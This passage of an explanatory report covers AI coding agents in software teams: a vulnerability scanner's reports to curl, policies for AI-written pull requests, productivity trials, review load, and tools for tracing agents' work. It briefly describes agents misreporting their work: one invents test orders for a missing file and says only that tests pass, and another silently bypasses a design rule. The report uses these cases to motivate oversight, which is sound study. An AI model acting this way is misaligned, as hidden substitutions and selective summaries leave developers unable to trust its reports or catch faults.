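Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities, soon put the new policy to the test. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Vulnerability, all minor | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
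| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, so a team that applied its suggested fix without checking it would have given curl the security flaw the report described.

Of the scanner's reports, 11% were confirmed vulnerabilities and 91% were real problems of some kind. The maintainers' repair work depends on the second figure. Some suggested fixes were almost correct, but more often a person had to analyse a long report and write the fix. On 18 November, 11 of the bugs were still open. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs that nobody had yet examined.

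Many of these problems would probably never affect a user. AI tools try unusual combinations of curl's options, whereas people tend to report problems they hit in actual use. Stenberg says it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. But the same scanner found the severe flaw from September, so leaving could mean missing the next serious one.

In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish about 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By 17 November, the team had confirmed 81. The team can partly keep up because a few people work on curl full time, which most projects can't afford.

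Stenberg also warned in April that attackers could find such flaws with the same tools before projects had time to fix them. He expected some projects to struggle with the growing backlog unless more maintainers joined.

Reporters can take over part of this work. Stenberg asks them to begin by explaining the problem and the harm it does, in a few sentences and in their own words. He says anyone who can't do this doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it. He also wants a small program that triggers the problem, which the team can later turn into a test, and a proposed fix, even if it is only 80% right. AI has made these programs much easier to supply, so there is less excuse for leaving one out.

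### What makes a stranger's pull request worth reviewing

A pull request can usually wait, unlike a report of a serious flaw, so maintainers can decide how much attention it deserves before they review it in detail. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 66.5% of respondents wanted the tests or CI to pass before they reviewed an AI-written pull request, and 56.9% wanted a clear description or purpose. Only 19.2% applied the same entry criteria whoever wrote the code.

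Respondents most often postponed or skipped a pull request because its description was vague or generic (64.9%). About half did so when a change in behaviour came without tests. Some also did so when the sender hadn't tried to fix failing CI (39.7%) or hadn't answered earlier comments (33.9%).

These answers, together with the evidence and known maintainer that reviewers demand inside a team, describe a reviewable contribution. It has a limited scope and a reason that fits the project. Its contributor has checked more than CI does, answers questions, and has arranged for someone to maintain the code after it is merged.

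Suppose the shop publishes its delivery calculator as open-source code, and a stranger sends a pull request that adds charges by weight. It changes 600 lines, passes CI and has a fluent description. But it doesn't explain why anyone needs the feature, whether the sender tried it on real orders, or who will update the rates when the courier changes them. The maintainer has to find this out before deciding whether to accept the change. Rahman and colleagues call this work left to the maintainer "reviewability debt". Unlike technical debt, the usual name for shortcuts in code that mostly take up time later, it takes up the reviewer's time immediately, even if the project rejects the change.

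The researchers derived the concept from what respondents wrote and did not measure the hours involved, but it helps explain why a polished pull request can be so irritating. A clear description used to suggest that its writer understood the change, because writing one took effort. Now a model can produce the description even if the sender doesn't understand the change.

Reviewers therefore look for signs that are harder to fake. Rahman and colleagues asked how much various signals would influence them when a newcomer sends an AI-written pull request. These are the shares who answered "highly" or "extremely":

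| Signal | Share |
|---|---:|
| Professional response to first feedback | 82.4% |
| Evidence of testing beyond "it works for me" | 81.2% |
| Appropriate scope | 77.8% |
| Response to failed CI or automated comments | 71.5% |
| Active GitHub profile | 23.4% |
| Stated plan to keep contributing | 21.3% |

The researchers argue that it is hard to respond well to feedback without understanding the change, but this may already be too optimistic. When Stenberg questioned the senders of bad reports, he often got a polite apology and more generated text, and felt he was talking to a bot through a go-between. An agent can also respond to a failed test run without its user's help. Asking specifically why the sender chose one approach over another is probably a better check, though a capable model may answer that too.

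### Written rules for AI contributions

Some projects now state in advance whether and how contributors may use AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found rules on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. Of these policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, 74% required a human to be involved, and 51% required people to disclose their use of AI.

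Disclosure is the easiest condition to set but one of the hardest to enforce, as curl's failed form shows. It may work better where senders lose nothing by being honest. Chen and colleagues, in another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, found more disclosure in projects with explicit AI policies. Even with an honest label, a reviewer can't tell whether the sender has checked the code.

In 33.3% of the 171 usable answers about what they would change in their team's guidelines, practitioners wanted evidence suited to the type of change, and in 17.5% they wanted limits on volume. One respondent suggested capping how many AI-written pull requests a contributor can have open at once. This would limit the number of submissions without requiring anyone to judge the quality of the code, but maintainers would still have to know which pull requests an AI had written. Capping all pull requests from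 new contributors would avoid that problem, but it would also slow down those who write their own code.

Projects also seem to be harsher in their policies than reviewers are in surveys. Hora and colleagues later analyzed 281 policies and found that closing pull requests aggressively was the most common countermeasure. Rahman and colleagues asked survey respondents about newcomers who seem to send AI-written code and move on. Only 12.6% said they would close what looked like unmodified AI output, while 55.6% would first ask the sender to show that they understood the change, and 38.1% wanted to discuss the problem before any pull request. Projects with too many submissions may need firmer rules than the average reviewer does. Respondents may also have described themselves as more patient than they are.

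### Whether stricter intake is fair to newcomers

One-time contributors now seem to have a harder time getting their work merged. Afroz and colleagues, whose work Rahman and colleagues summarise, studied 294 projects and estimated that the merge rate for these contributors was 18.18% lower than it would have been without AI. If projects would have merged 50 of every 100 such pull requests, they now merge about 41. The estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without AI, and we can't tell from it alone whether maintainers turned away good work or received more bad work.

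The argument for stricter rules is that maintainers have limited time, and reviewing a pull request that its sender never read leaves less of it for serious newcomers. Most respondents who wrote about differences in effort (57.0% of 128 usable answers) said they gave more help to people who had visibly put in work themselves. On this view, treating every submission alike would be unfair to people who prepare theirs carefully. Newcomers also don't need a reputation to meet the conditions reviewers value most, since anyone can keep a change small and explain how they tested it.

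One objection to such rules is that reviewers usually only guess whether AI wrote something. They may be unable to tell a person who used AI to correct their English from one who pasted in its output. A third of respondents (33.1%) would hold newcomers suspected of sending AI code to a higher standard than established contributors, so the same code could pass or fail depending on who sent it. Of the 128, 17.2% thought that only the quality of the code and the sender's responsibility for it should count.

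Newcomers may also get less teaching. Some reviewers said they had stopped writing long, educational comments on what looked like raw AI output, so a learner whose work is mistaken for it loses that help. Rejection can also drive people away. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Steinmacher and colleagues, done before coding agents existed, in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience discouraged them.

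Losing casual contributors might not greatly reduce the amount of code a project receives. An older count by Pinto and colleagues, also cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that they made up 49% of the people who had contributed to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the commits. But projects also need newcomers who may become long-term maintainers. Of the 43 people who wrote code for curl's release in September 2026, 29 were contributing code to it for the first time.

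Rules about the contribution are easier to defend than rules about the person or the tool. A rule such as "Add a test that fails on the old code" applies equally to everyone, and a newcomer can meet it the same day. A rejection that explains what is missing and lets the sender try again takes the maintainer a minute or two, or less with a template. Closing every contribution that sounds like AI saves more time, but some of the people turned away will have done the work. It is unclear how many. Rahman and colleagues surveyed people with experience of reviewing code, who have more to gain from strict rules than the newcomers who have to follow them.

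## Whether the time saved exceeds the time spent checking

An agent saves the developer the time it takes to write a change, but the developer still has to explain the task, check the result and ask for corrections. A colleague may also have to spend longer on the review. Even if both save time overall, the team doesn't necessarily release more software.

### A simple cost model

Suppose the online shop's developer could make a change by hand in 60 minutes. To delegate it, the developer spends *s* minutes specifying the task and *v* minutes checking each attempt. After a rejected attempt, writing a correction takes *c* minutes. If the developer accepts each attempt with the same probability *p*, the agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and every attempt except the last leads to a correction:

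```text
expected cost = s + v/p + c × (1/p − 1)
```

The following values are invented for illustration: 10 minutes to specify, 12 to check and 5 to correct.

| Chance of accepting an attempt | Average attempts | Developer's time | Time saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 1.25 | 26 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 50% | 2 | 39 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 30% | 3.3 | 62 minutes | −2 minutes |

With these values, delegation breaks even at an acceptance rate of about 31%. The real rate varies a lot with the task. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written fixes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The best score on FrontierCode 2.0 is also close to 50%.

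Checking time matters as much as the acceptance rate. If each check takes 24 minutes instead of 12, a task with a 50% acceptance rate takes 63 minutes, and the developer would have been faster alone. It is also hard to save time by delegating small tasks. If a 20-minute job takes 10 minutes to specify and 12 to check, delegating it takes longer than doing it, even if the agent always gets it right.

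The model also gives a rule for when to stop using the agent. After a rejected attempt, finishing with the agent takes another (*c* + *v*)/*p* minutes on average, regardless of the time already spent. That exceeds 60 minutes once *p* falls below 28%. A rejected attempt often suggests that the task is harder than it looked, so *p* may well be lower for the next attempt than the model assumes.

The formula leaves out time spent waiting for the agent. If the agent takes 15 minutes per attempt and the developer does nothing else meanwhile, the 39-minute task takes 69 minutes. Developers can avoid this by running several agents at once, but they still have to check everything themselves. At 39 minutes per task, a developer can finish at most 12 tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running, compared with eight by hand. Switching between tasks also takes time.

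It also leaves out what happens after the developer accepts the change. A colleague may need longer to review it, and a missed fault may surface months later. Pan and colleagues also found that agents do worse when they start from code that already fails its tests.

### What the early trials measured

Before agents became common, experiments with AI code completion looked encouraging. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Across 4,867 developers, access to the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

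In METR's early 2025 trial, by contrast, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them faster. The 16 experienced developers, from major open-source projects, chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which would take an hour or two. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

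This trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. But it measured the whole job, including the prompting and checking that developers may forget when judging how fast the agent was. It also tested AI where it had the least to offer, because people who know a project well can often make changes quickly by hand. The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time they save, including those in which developers say agents reduce their workload.

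### Why the next trial was harder to run

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits.

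The researchers consider even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss large time savings if developers don't submit the tasks where AI helps most. For example, a developer might have eight two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. Using AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will find no effect.

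The study also had problems unrelated to the choice of tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to speed up most. This supports the idea that the tasks developers chose not to submit would have raised the average, but it can't show by how much, since nobody has data on them.

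METR has since tried methods that need fewer resources. In one, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for the tasks in 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. But the method covers only work that people chose to give to an agent, and some of it might not have been worth doing by hand. On such tasks, the staff got extra work done but saved no time.

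In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times as high. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been in the first trial.

In the newest design, everyone works with AI. Participants in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) had eight hours to make a language model's training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result compares two models, so it can't be added to the earlier comparisons with no AI. Anyone can measure a script's running time by running it, so the gain may be smaller for work like the shop's voucher rules,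 where checking takes most of the effort.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Studies of individual tasks don't show what happens when a whole company writes more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

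The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of that increase. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and removed company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group. Its main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, and better models and automatic reviewers may have caused part of it, so the true effect on the company could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.09 times.

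Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11%.

The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive people may simply use AI more. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's early finding about experienced developers on mature projects. The company had no limit on its AI budget, and monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The researchers therefore regard their result as an upper bound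 for the industry.

### Who checked the extra work

The company opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviewers covered 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

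These percentages hide how much the total grew. A rough calculation, assuming that all the figures compare the same two periods, gives the following numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

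The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, and either approved the rest without comment or left the review to the software. Extra checking therefore didn't use up all the time developers saved, because people stopped doing much of the checking.

Whether that was a mistake depends on what got through. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly, but pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times per developer, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones. They found no sign that bug fixes followed AI-written changes unusually often, but they could match the two only by repository and date. A revert is also a drastic step. If the shop mischarges customers who use percentage vouchers, a developer will probably correct the function and leave the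 original change in place. The revert rate is therefore good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but only weak evidence about subtler problems.

Other projects have kept more of their human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI projects still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the data by contributor removed that gap, which suggests that a few very active people caused most of it.

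### From more code to finished software

A merged pull request isn't yet something a customer can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from the first line of code to the release, a packaged version for users. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today use AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

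| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. This is consistent with the doubling that He and colleagues found, because their study covers work only up to the pull request, where Demirer and colleagues also found a large increase.

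Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by "weak links". Finished software needs both code and human work, such as review and decisions about what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which is zero if one input can't replace the other at all and grows as replacement gets easier. The estimate here is 0.25. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, that value gives:

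```text
output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)
```

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code alone raises output to 1.21, and an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. The researchers' model chains several such stages together, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not their results.

*Kwa (2026)* is more optimistic about one company.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, he concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. His argument assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI users elsewhere write 17 times as many lines but make fewer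 than three times as many commits.

### Is review the bottleneck?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which analysed records from 718 firms, provides the best evidence that review holds teams back. After firms adopted agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. The number of completed tasks in the firms' planning software didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. These findings fit the accounts of the engineering leaders who told LeadDev that review capacity was their biggest bottleneck.

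Review can't explain the whole drop in gains between code and releases, though. Developers make commits before anyone reviews them, so the gap between 17.3 times as many lines and 2.8 times as many commits must have another cause, such as wordier code or larger commits.

Counting releases may also understate progress. A team that releases once a month has 12 releases a year whether each contains five improvements or fifteen. Chen and Stratton's measure is less affected by this because it counts tasks, and they found no evidence that the average task had become larger. Bundling more improvements into each release therefore probably explains only part of the gap. Delay may explain some of the rest, since code written in spring may not reach customers until autumn.

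People may not want the extra software. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or users may need more time to discover them. Faster code review would fix neither problem. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where finding an audience matters less.

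Review probably limits output at companies that insist on it. The company with the doubling target relaxed that limit and still merged 85% of its pull requests, down from 91%, despite a much higher volume. But He and colleagues didn't measure whether customers got more useful software as a result.

### Speed now, complexity later

The time saved on a change can also be lost long after the merge. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He, Miller and others, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that did not. According to Milanese and colleagues, it found a large but temporary gain in speed, and a lasting rise in complexity and in warnings from static analysis, which looks for likely problems without running the code.

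Complex code usually takes longer to understand and change, which could help explain why the gain in speed faded. Fading enthusiasm for a new tool could also explain it. A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found no maintenance penalty when other developers later extended code that people had written with AI. Both findings may be right, because an experiment can isolate the effect of a single piece of code, whereas a project accumulates many changes over months.

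Delegating the voucher change saved the shop's developer 34 minutes, but the duplicated delivery calculation could later lose the team more time than that. A colleague might update only one of the two copies and spend an hour finding out why some customers pay the wrong delivery charge. The team's records would still show two merged pull requests and no reverts.

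## Tools for following and correcting an agent's work

A diff shows only the end result of an agent's work. To find out how the agent arrived at a change, a developer has to read the session log, which lists every command, file and message in order, and few people have time for that. Newer tools are designed to make the log faster to read, or to let the developer return to the step where the work went wrong.

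### Turning the log into a diagram

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe VibeTrace, which is built on the open-source agent OpenCode and draws the session log as a flow chart. They first interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted agents' summaries because these described actions without evidence. VibeTrace therefore records each action with its output and duration, and distinguishes 12 kinds of action, such as reading a file, running a command or asking for permission.

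Every subtask gets its own chart. A larger symbol means the action took longer, and a red one means it failed. Clicking on a symbol opens the matching part of the conversation and the log.

This could help with the shop's missing order file, which the agent replaced with ten invented orders and left out of its summary. The log would contain something like this:

```text
read    last_month_orders.csv    failed: no such file
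write   test_orders.csv          10 orders
run     test_vouchers.py         passed
reply   "The voucher tests pass."
```

In VibeTrace, the first line would be red, so a developer would probably ask what happened to the file. But if the agent had listed the folder's contents and found the file missing, no action would have failed, and the chart would have no red symbol.

Developers can also use the chart to comment on a step, correct the final result, or start a new branch from any earlier step with a different instruction. One participant was building a website for meal suggestions and disliked the visual style the agent had chosen. He branched off just before the agent started building and told it to settle the design with him first. He didn't have to repeat the earlier discussion about features, and the old branch stayed visible for comparison.

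VibeTrace then turned his correction into a "skill", a stored instruction that the agent loads for similar tasks. For his next website, the agent asked about the design before building anything. Skills save developers from repeating themselves, but like guidance files they can become outdated, so someone has to check them.

### What the VibeTrace studies found

Yan and colleagues tested the charts with 20 people who had used coding agents. They took ten excerpts from real sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, asking what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Each participant answered five questions with VibeTrace's charts and five with OpenCode's ordinary text log. The researchers swapped the formats between two versions of the questionnaire so that easier excerpts wouldn't favour either format.

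Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with the charts and 76% with the log. They took an average of 44 seconds per question with the charts and 100 seconds with the log. Both differences were statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the charts make recorded events easier to find and explain, but not that they help people find more faults in code. Participants knew what they were looking for, whereas a reviewer often doesn't know whether anything is wrong. The shop's voucher function ignores percentage vouchers without causing an error, so every step in its chart could look successful.

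The questionnaire didn't test branching either. Eight expert users tried the whole system on two set tasks, a report on film profits and a web app that turns pictures into bead patterns. On average, they rated it 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, but they had no other tool to compare it with.

The researchers tested the skills separately on 20 benchmark tasks, running each one five times. With skills learned from 30 other tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 65% to 68%, which could be due to chance, and its average cost fell by 15.5%. The agent learned these skills using feedback from the benchmark's own tests. A developer giving the feedback instead could misjudge a result and teach the agent the wrong lesson.

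### Drift that a diff doesn't show

Changes that each look fine can together spoil a program's design. The April 2026 paper *Beyond the 'Diff'* calls this gradual drift "agentic entropy". As repeated or misplaced code builds up, developers understand the program less well, so they are less likely to notice the next problem.

The paper proposes a three-part framework. A person writes the program's design rules in a form that software can read. A monitor records the agent's tool calls and its stated reasons for them as the agent works. A "deviation detector" then compares each stated intention with the rules, and a graph shows the reviewer where they conflict.

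In the paper's example, a web application has a rule that all database access must go through one dedicated module. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue by adding a cache, which keeps frequently used data ready. The agent fills the cache by querying the database directly from another part of the program. The code passes its tests and makes the catalogue faster. The diff shows only a new import and a query, which look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the rule. But the agent recorded in its plan that it would bypass the module to save time, and the detector flags this.

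The framework could save reviewers from remembering every design rule, but someone has to write the rules and keep them current. The framework also depends on the agent stating its real reasons, which GPT-6.2 Astra's test results give some reason to doubt. In the database example, a simple check that stops other modules from querying the database would catch the problem without using the agent's reasoning.

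The paper also raises the concern that agents may tidy up strange-looking old code without knowing why it is there. For instance, a deliberate delay might prevent a rare fault. The agent's recorded reasoning could show that it considered the delay pointless, but if nobody documented the delay's purpose, the detector has no rule to apply.

The database example is the framework's only demonstration so far. *Beyond the 'Diff'* reports no user study, detection rate or count of false alarms. It predicts a large benefit for people who vibe code and a medium one for professionals.

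In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related tool of the same name with 12 developers, who used it in their own projects for a week. After each agent edit, the tool draws a map of the program's main parts and marks those that the agent added, changed or removed. One developer, who had asked for a more robust app, noticed a "-1" in the map's legend. It stood for a warning sound that the agent had removed. Another had asked the agent to divide a program into modules, but the map showed no new parts. The developer became suspicious, ran the code and found that it was broken.

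A map like this helps developers check the scope of a change faster, although they have to learn another view of the program. It can show that the agent touched the tax code during the voucher task, but not that a condition in the delivery code should use "greater than or equal to". Sahni and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the developers might have found the same problems in an ordinary diff.

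### Plans that a developer can change

In the plan modes of Claude Code, Cursor and other tools, the agent asks questions and waits for approval before editing code, so a misunderstanding takes little work to correct. Some tools also let people edit the plan directly. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research prototype in which the plan is a list of plain-language steps that both the user and the agent can change.

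For *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built a plan mode for spreadsheets and had 24 regular spreadsheet users complete one task with it and one without. With the plan mode, people sent fewer messages to refine the spreadsheet after the agent had begun editing (1.4 on average, compared with 2.2). But they sent more messages overall (5.3, compared with 3.6) and took longer (10.4 minutes, compared with 8.8). The finished spreadsheets were much the same.

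Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan they saw, and only two edited it directly, although 14 praised the option. But they answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, so the questions seem to have revealed more about what people wanted than the editable plan did. Developers may benefit more from such questions. The tasks included drawing up a budget and choosing a film, where a wrong assumption is easy to fix, whereas a coding agent that wrongly assumes gift cards reduce the price of an order may build that mistake into several files.

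An agent may also depart from its plan. *From Plan to Action* (2026) found that agents given a standard plan sometimes skipped steps, changed their order or added others, and that some models departed from the plan more than others. Agents followed the plan more closely on the tasks they solved, but this may be because easy tasks are also easier to do as planned.

Plans could help later reviewers understand why a change exists, but few projects seem to keep them. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched the standard plan folders of 36,710 GitHub projects and found 85 plans, 66 of them in a single project. Developers had revised only seven of them after first saving them. Some projects may keep plans in other folders, which the search didn't cover.

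### Checkpoints and what they leave out

A checkpoint lets the developer return to an earlier state if the agent's work goes wrong. Claude Code creates one before every prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer can press escape twice, choose an earlier prompt, and restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only the files lets the developer undo faulty code and keep a sound discussion.

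This makes it cheap to try a risky idea, as long as the developer knows what a checkpoint covers:

| Change | Does rewinding undo it? |
|---|---|
| Claude edits a file with its editing tool | Yes |
| Claude changes or deletes a file with a shell command | No |
| A helper agent edits a file in the background | No |
| The developer edits a file in another program | Usually not |

If an agent's script empties the shop's order table, rewinding to a checkpoint restores the code but not the orders. Anthropic says checkpoints don't replace version control, but version control wouldn't bring back the orders either.

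*Planarian* (2026) describes a checkpoint system that saves files, running programs and the affected data in remote services together. If an agent creates a file and registers it in a database, a rollback undoes both. The agent keeps a record of the failed attempt, so it can avoid repeating it.

Starting again sometimes works better than returning to a saved state. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) compared the two on five programming tasks, with five trials of each and the same token budget. Fresh attempts succeeded in 17 of the 25 trials, while branching from automatically chosen snapshots succeeded in 6. Some snapshots already contained a wrong solution, which the next agent built on. The new agent also had to use part of its budget to work out what the previous one had done.

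On a sixth task, the agent's progress was stored in a database outside the project's files. The agent solved this task in four of five trials when full snapshots were restored, but in none when it started afresh or when only the code was restored. The researchers had designed the task to show when snapshots help, and Graviet works for Daytona, which supplied the snapshot technology. A developer may also choose a better return point than the automatic method did. The safest checkpoint is one from before the first wrong decision, even if returning to it discards some working code.

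### Splitting a large change for review

Agents often put too much into one pull request. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of agents' pull requests combined several tasks, and that "too large" was among the three most common reasons for rejecting them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found agents' large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code.

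A developer can ask the agent for a series of smaller pull requests, each building on the one before, a practice programmers call stacking. For the shop's vouchers, the first could calculate the reduced price, the second could use that price for the delivery charge, and the third could update the checkout page. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (2026) notes that GitHub was trying out built-in support for stacking in 2026. Some teams enforce smaller changes, and 18% of developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues mentioned blocking large pull requests.

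Splitting an agent's change into several pull requests makes each one easier to read, and a reviewer can reject one without losing the rest. But it also means more pull requests to track and more CI runs. If the first one changes after review, the agent may also have to redo the others.

Splitting a change into several pull requests can also hide omissions. Reviewers quoted in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) already find it hard to notice which files should have changed but didn't. If the shop raises its free-delivery threshold and the first pull request leaves the old figure on the checkout page, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent missed it or will change it in the next one. A list of the planned parts helps, but someone should still test the whole feature when it's finished.

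Bloomberg's Pomona avoids the problem by giving its agent small tasks from the start. It opened 39 pull requests for its first team in three months, according to *Pomona* (2026). A team member started each one by hand, because the team wanted to control how many arrived. Small tasks suit routine clean-up better than new features, which may not divide into independent parts.

### Dashboards for several agents

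A developer who runs several agents also has to remember what each one is doing and notice when one gets stuck. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a screen that lists Claude Code sessions in groups such as "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed". The developer can read an agent's question and answer it from the list, or open the full conversation.

Each row has a one-line summary written by a small language model. If the agent has opened a pull request, its number appears next to the summary, in a colour that depends on the pull request's status. Green means that the automatic checks have passed and no review is blocking the change. Yellow can mean that the checks are still running, that they have failed or that the change is waiting for review.

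The number is more reliable than the summary because it comes from the test results, but it applies to the whole pull request. The claim "Percentage vouchers now work" could appear in the summary next to a green number even if no test uses a percentage voucher. A more useful summary would link each claim to a particular test and its output, and show whether that test failed on the old code. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* also wants pull requests to include the prompts that led to the change. These additions give reviewers more to read, so they are most worthwhile for claims about risky behaviour.

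*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a dashboard helps. The tool plans which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a record of each session, and shows which agents have finished or need help. If two tasks change the same file, it suggests doing one after the other. Sixteen people from one company did one set of six small programming tasks with the tool and another set with only GitHub Copilot's usual tools, with 20 minutes for each set.

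| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last two were not. People completed tasks 63% faster. The dashboard made it much easier to see when an agent needed them, though it didn't clearly help them decide what to tell the agent.

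The gain in speed would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because nobody in the study had to review or merge the code. The researchers checked that participants had implemented the tasks they reported as finished, but didn't measure whether people could spot mistakes. The planning tool may also account for much of the gain, since the study tested all the features together.

### When a readable summary replaces inspection

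Some participants paid less attention to the code when they used ParallelPilot. One said it made them less likely to ask follow-up questions and "deeply inspect" the work, and another said they hadn't been thinking as hard. Others had found that switching between sessions by hand refreshed their memory of what each agent was doing. The dashboard saved them that effort, but they knew less about the code when they had to step in.

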